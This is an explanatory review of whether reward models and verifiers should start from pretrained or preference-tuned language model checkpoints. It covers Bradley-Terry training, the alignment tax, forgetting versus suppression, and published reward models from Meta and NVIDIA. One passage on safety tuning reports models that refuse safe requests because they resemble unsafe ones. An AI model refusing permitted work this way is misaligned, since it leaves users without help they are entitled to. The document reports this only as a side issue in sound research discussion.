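# Initialising Reward Models and Verifiers from Base or Aligned Language Models

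## What reward models and verifiers are, and why their starting point matters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Having people judge every answer that a large language model produces in training would cost too much, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores for the remaining answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known application, developers use those scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the answers. A verifier estimates only whether an answer, or one step in an answer, is correct.

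Builders almost never train reward models or verifiers from scratch. They choose a saved set of weights from an existing language model, called the starting checkpoint, and train it further. One checkpoint may have been trained only to predict text, while another has also been tuned to follow instructions and please its users. In *RLHF Deciphered*, a survey of the field, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) identify size and initialisation as critical to how well a reward model performs. Researchers have studied size extensively, but initialisation much less.

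### From next-word prediction to a single score

A language model has two parts. The backbone reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns it into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation *h*. The unembedding matrix then converts *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine which token is likely to come next. To make a reward model, the builder throws away the unembedding matrix and attaches a scalar head, a single vector of weights *u* as long as *h*. The reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* is the inner product of the two:

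$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, usually taken at the last token, once the backbone has processed the whole answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the language model's output layer with a head like this for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. The new head's weights start out random. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a careful reproduction of early OpenAI work on summarisation, draws them from a normal distribution. So before training, every distinction available to the reward model comes from the backbone.

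The training data are comparisons. Each has a prompt, an answer *y⁺* that a judge chose and an answer *y⁻* that the judge rejected. Nobody has said what number either answer deserves, so the builder needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength *p* and sets the chance that item *i* beats item *j* at *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*). If we write each strength as *e^r*, the chance depends only on the difference between the two scores:

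$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma(r^+ - r^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^-)}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's actual choice:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1.0, the predicted preference is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the judge had picked the other answer, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.31. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.2, so a reward has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the answers written by their labelers averaged zero. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert presents Bradley-Terry as a convenient approximation that worked in early projects and remained in use.

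Such data contains little signal. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are so similar that the model overfit after a single pass over a shuffled pool, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together in one batch. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the labelers predicted those labelers' preferences with 72% accuracy and the held-out fifth's preferences with 70%.

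### Kinds of reward model and verifier

The model just described is a scalar reward model, which learns from pairs of answers and gives each whole answer one number. An outcome verifier instead learns from answers labelled correct or incorrect, and outputs a probability of correctness at every token. A process verifier scores the intermediate steps of a solution, typically by predicting at the end of each step whether a human marked it incorrect, neutral or correct. A generative judge keeps its unembedding matrix. It either writes a verdict in words or is asked whether the answer is good, in which case the probability of the token "Yes" is the score.

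These terms are used inconsistently. Lambert warns that some papers use "outcome reward model" for a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. That is still a scalar reward model, with the correct answer treated as the preferred one.

### The ladder of starting checkpoints

A developer who tunes a model in stages produces a checkpoint at each stage, and a reward model can start from any of them. Models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B illustrate this, because the Allen Institute for AI tuned the same pretrained weights that Meta used for its chat model and released the intermediate checkpoints under the name Tülu 3.

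| Rung | What the developer has done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Pretraining on text only | Llama 3.1 8B |
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | Added training on example answers to instructions | Tülu 3 8B SFT |
| Preference-tuned | Added training towards answers that judges prefer, here by direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Tülu 3 8B DPO |
| Full instruct | Released a chat model after a mixture of all these, often with other reinforcement learning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |

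Published reward models start from checkpoints at different stages of training. *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals In RLHF* (2024) starts from the pretrained Llama 3 8B. *The N+ Implementation Details* starts from an SFT model. *GRAM* (2025), a generative reward model, starts from two of Meta's Instruct checkpoints.

InstructGPT is harder to classify because the 2022 paper describes two starting points for its reward model. The main text describes the reward model as starting from the SFT model, but according to an appendix, the final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on about nine public language datasets, mostly for "historical reasons". The paper also reports that starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results, but it gives no figures. For a long time that remark was a good part of the public evidence on the question, though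 it concerned models that are now very old.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "base model". *Boosting Deductive Reasoning* uses the term for a pretrained model, which is the strict sense. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of reward models, use it for whatever checkpoint a reward model started from, including Llama 3.1 Instruct. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use it for both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of a model. A claim that "the choice of base model matters" may therefore be about the model family, the training stage, or both. Using "starting checkpoint" for the broader sense avoids this ambiguity and reserves "base model" for the pretrained model.

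### Why the starting point survives training

The starting point matters first because reward models are trained on far less data than language models see in pretraining. *The N+ Implementation Details* trains its reward models on 92,858 comparisons, and *GRAM* uses 400,000 samples. *Boosting Deductive Reasoning* takes about 270,000 pairs from a general preference dataset, and most of its reward models add between 8,000 and 16,000 pairs on logic. Meta put the pretraining corpus of Llama 3.1 at roughly 15 trillion tokens. Even if each *GRAM* sample were a thousand tokens long, all of them together would be less than 1/30,000 of that corpus.

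Developers also train reward models lightly. Ouyang and colleagues made one pass over the data at a low learning rate and found that more passes quickly overfitted the model. A limit of one pass may be too strict, since 8 of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained had two. Even two passes over a small dataset are little training for a model with billions of weights.

Chaudhari and colleagues describe reward modelling in Bayesian terms, as a search for the parameters that best combine the evidence, which is human feedback, with a prior over possible reward functions. They tie the prior to the regularisation that builders apply in training. The starting checkpoint also seems to be part of the prior, because with little feedback the trained model stays close to it.

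None of this explains *which* properties carry over. For that the most useful analysis comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They take one training pair and work out what a single gradient step on it does to the score of some other answer *ȳ* to some other prompt *x̄*. If the backbone stays fixed and only the head learns, the change is

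$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta \, g \, \langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *g* = *σ*(*r⁻* − *r⁺*) is the probability that the model had put on the wrong choice (0.27 in the example with scores of 1.2 and 0.2). The rest is geometry. A new answer gains score if its hidden representation lines up with the chosen answer's more than with the rejected one's, and it loses score in the opposite case. The words in the answers appear nowhere except through *h*.

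Suppose, for example, that a starting checkpoint represents each answer with two numbers, the first for politeness and the second for correct arithmetic. The chosen answer is polite and correct, (1, 1), and the rejected answer is polite and wrong, (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the training step raises the score of every answer with correct arithmetic and doesn't change the weight on politeness. A checkpoint with no arithmetic feature would represent both answers as (1, 0). The difference would then be zero, and the head would learn nothing from the same preference label.

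From this, Razin and colleagues conclude that how far a scalar reward model generalises depends largely on the structure of its hidden representations, which comes from pretraining and sometimes post-training. They also prove that, in a simplified setting with one-token answers, the head converges to the direction that separates chosen from rejected training answers by the widest margin. The reward model then correctly ranks every unseen pair that this direction ranks correctly. The training comparisons determine the direction within the representation space of the starting checkpoint.

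The analysis assumes a frozen backbone, but builders seldom freeze it. Training every weight adds terms to the equation, and the model could in principle learn a missing feature. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this and report experiments that trained all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one, they wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, trained reward models to prefer agreement, and tested them on paraphrases that used different words. The scalar reward models ranked every paraphrase correctly. So the analysis holds up where the needed feature already exists. These experiments do not settle whether 100,000 comparisons can build a feature that the checkpoint lacks.

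A footnote on the same experiment gives a rare direct comparison of base and instruct checkpoints. On the paraphrased pairs, the inner product that should be positive under the theory was positive in 100% of cases for instruct checkpoints and about 97% for base ones. Distinguishing agreement from disagreement is about as easy a test as one could choose, so the small gap is weak evidence about harder distinctions.

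The paper mainly compares scalar reward models, which it calls explicit, with implicit ones. Any language model can serve as an implicit reward model without a new head. The reward is *β* ln [*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*_ref(*y*|*x*)], a constant times the log of how many times likelier the answer has become since training began. DPO relies on this quantity. The two kinds of model can share the starting checkpoint, the data and the loss, yet the implicit ones scored about 2% on the paraphrase test, far below chance. This happens because their update depends on the particular tokens in each answer as well as on the representations, so raising the reward of a chosen answer can lower the reward of its paraphrase.

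The gap was smaller on real data but in the same direction. Implicit reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, did worse than scalar-head models on paraphrased and translated answers. They did as well or better when the test moved from chat to mathematics or code, so a scalar head does not guarantee better generalisation.

An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once, which are easy to check and hard to find. The implicit reward model told valid cycles from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the scalar one, but could not generate a single valid cycle. This is evidence against a popular explanation of the gap, that an implicit reward model must learn to produce good answers, which is harder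 than recognising them.

Studies of full-scale reward models also suggest that the starting point matters. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several checkpoints and found that abilities gained in post-training appear to carry over to the reward model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, Google's open models, lean towards different values even when trained on the same preference data.

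### Two uses, and two meanings of "good"

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-*n*. The policy writes *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change. If the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers likelier. The developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the initial policy *π*_ref, so that training maximises

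$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the new and old policies assign to the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient *β* sets how heavily divergence from the old policy is penalised, and it is usually small. Ouyang and colleagues set it at 0.02, and Malik and colleagues at 0.05.

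In the known solution to this problem, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by *e^(r/β)* and rescales. The reward model was only 73% confident that the answer scoring 1.2 was better than the one scoring 0.2, but with *β* at 0.05 the optimum multiplies the odds between them by *e*²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Real training only approximates that optimum, but it still pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. Much of what scores highest will look unlike the answers in the comparison data. Chaudhari and colleagues expect most of the inputs that a reward model receives in this phase to be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike its training data. No human judgements near those inputs can correct a score, so the checkpoint's features matter most.

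Researchers normally grade reward models by accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. *RewardBench 2* uses a harder version with 1,865 prompts. Most have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on those. Accuracy is a good guide to best-of-*n* performance, as expected, since best-of-*n* uses only the ordering of the answers. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and results on other tasks when each reward model picked the best of 16 answers.

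The results were different for reinforcement learning. The same team ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 generally brought the policy to about the same level, around 60. The exceptions were reward models that came from a different lineage than the policy or had been trained on a different mix of prompts. With these, results fell sharply whatever the benchmark score.

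Part of the explanation is that accuracy does not measure the size of the gaps between rewards. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly, but with gaps of a thousandth of a point, would have perfect accuracy and give the policy almost no signal to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low variance in the rewards across a policy's own answers makes learning slow, however accurate the reward model. Since the variance depends on which answers the policy generates, a reward model that trains one policy well can fail with another. Comparing starting checkpoints by benchmark accuracy alone does not account for this variance.

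### The choice

A builder with a fixed stock of comparisons must choose which model's features the new head will use. One view is that the base model is better, because preference training can reduce a model's capability (the "alignment tax") and a judge needs the whole range. Another is that an aligned model, one that has been through preference tuning, is better because its training has already sharpened distinctions that human judges care about, such as whether an answer did what the user asked. A third is that neither checkpoint is ready, and the builder should first train at scale on cheap comparisons, such as ranked answers from a programming forum, before using the expensive human data. These approaches can be combined. *GRAM*, for example, starts from an instruct model and still trains in two stages.

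## What preference training can take away, and the case for the base model

The argument for starting a reward model from the base model is that preference tuning does more harm than good. A reward model needs broad knowledge and the ability to tell similar answers apart, and preference tuning narrows or damages some of both. The reward model gains little in return because it never has to hold a conversation.

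Each step in this argument is plausible but could be wrong. Preference tuning may damage only abilities that a judge doesn't use, or the model may keep the knowledge but stop expressing it. Nearly all the evidence of damage also comes from models that write answers, so it may not apply to scalar reward models, which output only a score.

### The alignment tax

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports some of the first measurements of the alignment tax, made without any preference tuning. Researchers at Anthropic gave language models with up to 52 billion parameters a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate.

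On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered the scores of models of every size, though changing the test's formatting affected scores far more. A prompt does not change a model's weights, so lost knowledge cannot explain these drops. Askell and colleagues thought the prompt confused small models, and they warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

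Reinforcement learning did carry one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public language benchmarks as well as on customers' requests. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 (base) | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
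|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about numbers in a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether a conclusion follows from a passage (%) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

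PPO lowered the model's score by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation, but raised it by 10 on RTE, which is closer than translation to what a judge does. The SFT column shows a model trained for 16 passes over the example answers. The PPO models started from a different one, trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in, so the SFT column is not an intermediate stage on the way to PPO.

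The last column shows the repair. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text:

$$\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\ln \pi(x)\right]$$

They set *γ* to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every training episode. Most of the losses disappeared, and labelers liked the answers about as much as before. Some gaps remained, including on SQuADv2, where the repaired model scored 59.9 without worked examples in the prompt, compared with 64.3 for GPT-3.

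Larger models do not always show an alignment tax. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also from Anthropic, reported "severe" taxes in smaller models after RLHF, but its 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than before on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with them. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already fine-tuned on code. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's Sparrow, found a negligible tax on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and none on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

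InstructGPT was the largest of the three models, so size cannot explain why it lost so much. The type of test may explain part of the loss. MMLU offers a fixed set of answers, while SQuADv2 and translation are scored on text that the model writes, so a change in writing style can lower the score. For reward models, the results on small models are more worrying. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, and many reward models today have 8 billion parameters or fewer. These sizes are within or near the range where Anthropic saw severe losses, although an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 was trained on far more text than one from 2022.

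Some capability is lost before preference tuning begins, so an SFT checkpoint is not automatically a safe compromise between base and aligned models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models that Ouyang and colleagues trained, SFT alone cut the SQuADv2 score from 58.9 to 46.6, slightly further than PPO did. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) also found that SFT lowered the average score of GPT-J, an early open model, on a varied set of tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on short examples alone significantly reduced the model's ability to handle long documents, which Meta had trained into it during pretraining. Meta got the best balance when long examples made up 0.1% of the mix. DPO on short examples did no further harm, which Meta suspects is because it took fewer training steps.

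Preference tuning adds to the cost as it proceeds. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew as training pushed the reward higher. It compared several remedies, and the best trade-off came from one of the simplest, which averages the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta = \alpha \, \theta_{after} + (1-\alpha) \, \theta_{before}$$

A developer who has both checkpoints can average them without further training by picking *α* between 0 and 1. The developer could then initialise a reward model from this average.

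The design of the reward also affects how much performance is lost. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reduced the losses on a set of standard language tasks by scoring responses differently for different kinds of query, and removing any component of its reward made the losses clearly worse.

These results suggest that the tax depends more on the training recipe than on preference tuning itself. An aligned model may have lost very little if its developer mixed in pretraining text or averaged weights. Practitioners still plan for some loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to monitor benchmarks during reinforcement learning and stop when the tax passes a threshold, typically a drop of 2–5% on MMLU.

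### Forgetting, narrowing and overconfidence

The simplest mechanism behind the alignment tax is forgetting. A model's abilities share the same weights, but the training objective measures performance only on the prompts in the training set. An update that improves a chat answer can therefore make translation worse without the damage showing up in the loss.

This probably explains why a stronger KL penalty did not fully protect the old abilities in the InstructGPT paper. To hold the 1.3-billion-parameter policy closer to its starting point, Ouyang and colleagues raised *β* to 2.0, a hundred times its default. The losses on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully disappear, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty compares the new and old policies on answers to customers' prompts, so it provides little protection on other text. The pretraining term covers text of every kind, but its protection weakened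 when the team doubled the length of training, and the small model fell just below GPT-3 on both tests.

A different mechanism narrows the range of answers. The factor *e^(r/β)* in RLHF's ideal policy turns small differences in reward into large differences in frequency. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, apply this to questions on which people reasonably disagree. If every answer from perspective *A* earns at least Δ more reward than every answer from perspective *B*, then

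$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)} \; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose 55% of labelers prefer *A*. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to their pooled choices learns a gap of ln(55/45), or 0.20. With *β* at 0.05, this gap multiplies the odds of *A* by *e*⁴, about 55. A model that had expressed the two perspectives equally often would then express *A* 98% of the time, even though 45% of the labelers preferred the other.

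Ouyang and colleagues found a similar effect when testing for social bias. They showed models pairs of near-identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and computed the entropy of the model's choice. Entropy is 1 bit when both sentences are equally likely and 0 when one has all the probability. On one set of pairs, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 0.41 bits, the PPO model 0.33 and the SFT model 0.24. The PPO model trained with pretraining text matched GPT-3 at 0.41. The tuned models seemed more certain of their choices whether or not those choices were stereotypes. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the alignment tax as a trade-off between alignment and the entropy of the outputs.

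Overconfidence is a related problem. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO makes models overconfident, and temperature scaling reduces the problem. Temperature scaling divides the model's token scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If two candidate answers score 4 and 0, the model puts 98% on the first. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers that to 88%. Since the order of the answers stays the same, the model has not lost knowledge if a single constant can correct its overconfidence.

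Overconfidence from preference tuning should hardly affect a scalar reward model, which discards the token scores and learns a new scale from the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss also penalises confident mistakes. A generative judge is more at risk because it scores answers through the same output layer that became overconfident, and only the judge's own training can correct that.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

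For every loss in the table, it matters whether preference tuning erased a distinction from the model's hidden state or changed only what the model tends to write. If it changed only what the model tends to write, the hidden state may still contain everything the reward head needs. A small set of comparisons is unlikely to restore a distinction that tuning erased.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives practical tests for distinguishing suppression from forgetting. If careful prompting or a few worked examples restore an ability, it was only suppressed. If the base model succeeds and the tuned model fails completely, the ability has been forgotten. The guide uses "alignment tax" only for suppression, while most papers use the term more broadly.

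InstructGPT gives mixed results on the test with worked examples. On DROP, the PPO model trailed GPT-3 by 14 points without examples and by 7 with them, so about half the loss looks like suppression. On SQuADv2, the gap fell only from 21 points to 18. That seems to favour forgetting, but F1 measures word overlap with the expected answer, so it can mark down correct answers for extra words. If the expected answer is "Paris" and the model writes "It was signed in Paris", it scores 0.33. On HellaSwag, which is scored using the probabilities of fixed options, the PPO model lost only 3 points. These scores don't show how much of the SQuADv2 loss would matter to a judge.

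Dierking and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments to separate what a model says by default from what it can still do. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They fine-tuned a copy of each model towards each end of six dimensions. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 all received SFT, and the team also ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. At checkpoints along the way, they measured three things on questions that the models had not seen in training:

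- **Default:** which action the model chose when the prompt favoured neither side.
- **Steering:** whether it could follow either side when the prompt told it to.
- **Recognition:** whether it could match a description of each side to the right action.

Under SFT, models came to choose the trained side by default on nearly every question early in the first pass over the data. Steering then declined, and recognition often declined at a similar rate. Weaker regularisation made steering worse under both RLHF and DPO. When steering failed, recognition had usually failed too. A smaller set of cases looked like refusals by a model that could still recognise which action matched.

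This counts against aligned checkpoints more than a collapsed default would, because matching an answer to a described standard is roughly what a reward model does. In a more encouraging follow-up experiment, the team took Llama checkpoints whose steering and recognition had fallen to nearly zero and trained them on recognition questions with correct answers. After a small number of updates, both measures exceeded 90% on unseen questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. Dierking and colleagues note that the steering and recognition prompts are worded alike, so some of the gain in steering may come from practice on a similar task.

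A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both descriptions correctly, so random guessing would pass about a quarter of the questions. Models with near-zero scores, far below that level, have not simply lost the information. They most likely chose the trained side's action under both descriptions, as they did when steering failed. A model can only do that on unseen questions if it still distinguishes the two actions, and a scalar head needs that distinction. Free-form answers also suggest that the information survives. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing action could still argue for it, although further training eroded this ability too.

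So the loss in these runs looks mostly like suppression. But the runs were deliberately one-sided, while the post-training of a deployed model mixes many objectives. The repair also used examples from both sides, and reward-model training resembles it only where the comparisons happen to cover the distinction the checkpoint has suppressed.

The update formula from Razin and colleagues shows how suppression may also weaken a feature's effect more than it first appears to. In the earlier example with politeness and arithmetic, suppose preference tuning shrank the arithmetic number from 1 to 0.1. The arithmetic difference between the chosen and rejected answers would shrink to a tenth, and so would the arithmetic number of every new answer. The same comparison would then move the score of a correct new answer by 0.01 instead of 1. Nobody has shown that preference tuning shrinks features like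 this, but reward models get so little training that a feature could go unused even if it was only weakened, not removed.

Excessive safety tuning may do more lasting damage. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* describes models that refuse safe requests because they resemble unsafe ones. The reward head can ignore this tendency if tuning has only made the model too ready to refuse. But if tuning has moved the hidden states of safe and unsafe requests closer together, a reward model built on that checkpoint will also have trouble separating them. A base model has had no safety tuning that could cause this problem.

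Developers can also prevent some of the narrowing. Dierking and colleagues propose specifying how often each perspective should appear and penalising the policy for departing from that mix. In their analysis, the penalty changes how often each perspective appears, but the distribution of answers within each perspective is the same as under ordinary RLHF. They have tested a practical version in only two settings, both with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it moved the outputs closer to the target mix.

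### Reward models built from pretrained checkpoints

Some of the best-documented reward models of 2024 started from base models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes training a reward model from the pretrained checkpoint as the first step of post-training. Meta then used the reward model for rejection sampling, usually choosing among 10 to 30 answers per prompt from its latest chat model. It added the highest-scoring answers to the SFT data, fine-tuned the pretrained language model on that data, and then applied DPO. Meta ran this cycle six times, each time training the reward model on all the preference data collected so far.

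Meta gives no reason for starting from the pretrained checkpoint. In the first round it had little choice, because the reward model helped to create the data for the first aligned Llama 3. Aligned checkpoints were available from the second round on. Meta may have kept using the pretrained one because it thought that was the better starting point, or because it was convenient.

The report includes some evidence on whether such a judge contributes something different. When Meta filtered its training data for quality, it used both the reward model's scores and ratings from a prompted Llama 3 checkpoint. The two often disagreed, and accepting examples that either rated highly found the largest share of the good ones on an internal test. The judges differed in format as well as training, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to the starting checkpoint alone.

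The chip maker NVIDIA gives more of an explanation in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). It built its reward model on Nemotron-4-340B-Base, with a head that produces five numbers, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It trained the head on human ratings of each quality instead of on comparisons, which it says is better at separating real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length. The final reward is a weighted sum of the five:

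$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k \langle u_k, h_{x,y} \rangle = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k u_k,\; h_{x,y} \Big\rangle$$

This is still one inner product with the hidden representation, so the reward model depends on the backbone's features just as an ordinary scalar reward model does.

With only about 10,000 human-annotated examples, the model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. That was the highest score at the time, ahead of 89.5% for a model from Cohere and 85.9% for a version of GPT-4. NVIDIA attributed the result to the strength of the base model, the quality of the data and the method. It also found that the reward model ranked answers that are hard to tell apart with 87% accuracy, against 54% for a prompted language model. It then used the reward model to label most of the later preference data.

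*HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the dataset used to train that model, reports a second reward model trained on the same data from the Llama 3 70B base model, which scored 88.8%. The paper concludes that more capable base models can yield more powerful reward models. The two starting checkpoints differ in size, developer and pretraining data, so the comparison supports the first step of the argument, that a judge benefits from general capability. It doesn't show whether an aligned version of either model would have done better or worse.

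The Nemotron base model was also not strictly a base model. After pretraining it on 8 trillion tokens, NVIDIA trained it on another trillion, which included a small number of question-and-answer examples like those used in alignment. The model had no preference tuning, so it could not have lost capabilities at that stage, but it had already been trained on some text in the format that reward models score.

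Askell and colleagues also started their preference models from pretrained language models, adding an intermediate training stage on public comparisons in some experiments. More recent research often starts from aligned models instead. *RRC* (2026), a method for turning a generative judge's rankings into rewards, starts its reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) took many of its 40 candidates from chat and instruct releases. These choices don't show that aligned checkpoints are better, but they do suggest that researchers aren't avoiding them for fear of the alignment tax.

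### What the base model lacks

The main reply to the base-model view is that preference tuning has drawbacks but still gives a judge significant benefits. A judge may not have to chat, but it has to understand what the user asked for, and instruction training gives it practice at this. To score an answer to a request for three paragraphs without jargon, for example, a reward model has to represent the request as a set of conditions and check the answer against each one. A base model has seen plenty of instructions, but it was trained only to predict what text comes next.

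The most direct evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, who found that every post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B they tried made a better reward model than the base version. If the alignment tax damages features that a judge needs, the gains from post-training outweighed that damage in their experiments.

The question about losses also applies to gains. On TruthfulQA, the PPO model that Ouyang and colleagues trained gave true answers 75% of the time with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, compared with 28% for GPT-3. The tuned model may represent truth more clearly, which would help a reward head. Or GPT-3 may have represented it just as well but imitated misconceptions common on the internet, in which case the improvement would not help a judge. Benchmark scores for written answers are not enough to determine which explanation is right, for gains or for losses.

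Base models are also at a disadvantage because of formatting. Meta designed Llama 3's chat format as part of post-training, with special tokens to mark who is speaking and where a message ends. *HelpSteer2*'s reward models compute their score from the representation of the token that ends the response. If a pretrained checkpoint was rarely or never trained on such a token, the token's representation starts out with little useful structure, and some of the scarce preference data has to go into teaching the model to summarise the answer there. An aligned checkpoint has already learned what the token means, but not how to grade the answer before it.

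These handicaps may matter less in larger models. Meta and NVIDIA succeeded with base models of 70 to 405 billion parameters, while the experiments in which the base model came last used 8 billion. A very large model might learn the format and the habit of checking instructions from a few thousand examples, whereas a small one needs post-training to learn them. Training reward models on the same comparisons from the base and aligned versions of one 70-billion-parameter model would test this directly.

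## What post-training adds, and the case for the aligned model

The case for starting from an aligned model is that post-training has already taught it to interpret requests, so a reward model built on it can use its few comparisons to learn the finer distinction of which answers people prefer.

This argument is mostly about instruction training (SFT), though, which is only one part of post-training. A developer with a checkpoint from each stage needs to know which stage brings the benefit.

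### The reasons builders give

*Llama 2* (2023) gives the best-known reason for starting from an aligned model. Meta initialised its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that both models would benefit from the knowledge acquired in pretraining. In Meta's words, the reward model "knows" what the chat model knows.

Suppose the chat model has learned that grapefruit interferes with a certain drug, and it warns a user. A reward model that hasn't learned this can't tell the warning from an invented one, so it has to score them on tone or length. Reinforcement learning would then encourage invented warnings as much as true ones.

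That is a good reason to build the reward model from the same family as the policy, but not to choose the chat model over the base model. Both went through the same pretraining, so a reward model started from the Llama 2 base model would have had access to the same facts. Meta also wanted its reward model to judge Llama 2-Chat's answers specifically, and a chat checkpoint may be better suited to that. Even so, Meta started the Llama 3 reward model from the pretrained checkpoint a year later.

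Teams probably start reward models from an SFT model partly because of the order of training. In the InstructGPT recipe, SFT comes first, the reward model second and PPO third, so when a team builds its first reward model, the SFT checkpoint is the most advanced one it has. Malik and colleagues describe starting from an SFT model as standard practice for the *first* reward model and note that later rounds could start from a model that RLHF has already improved. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) still gives the SFT model as the starting point when it describes RLHF, without arguing for that choice.

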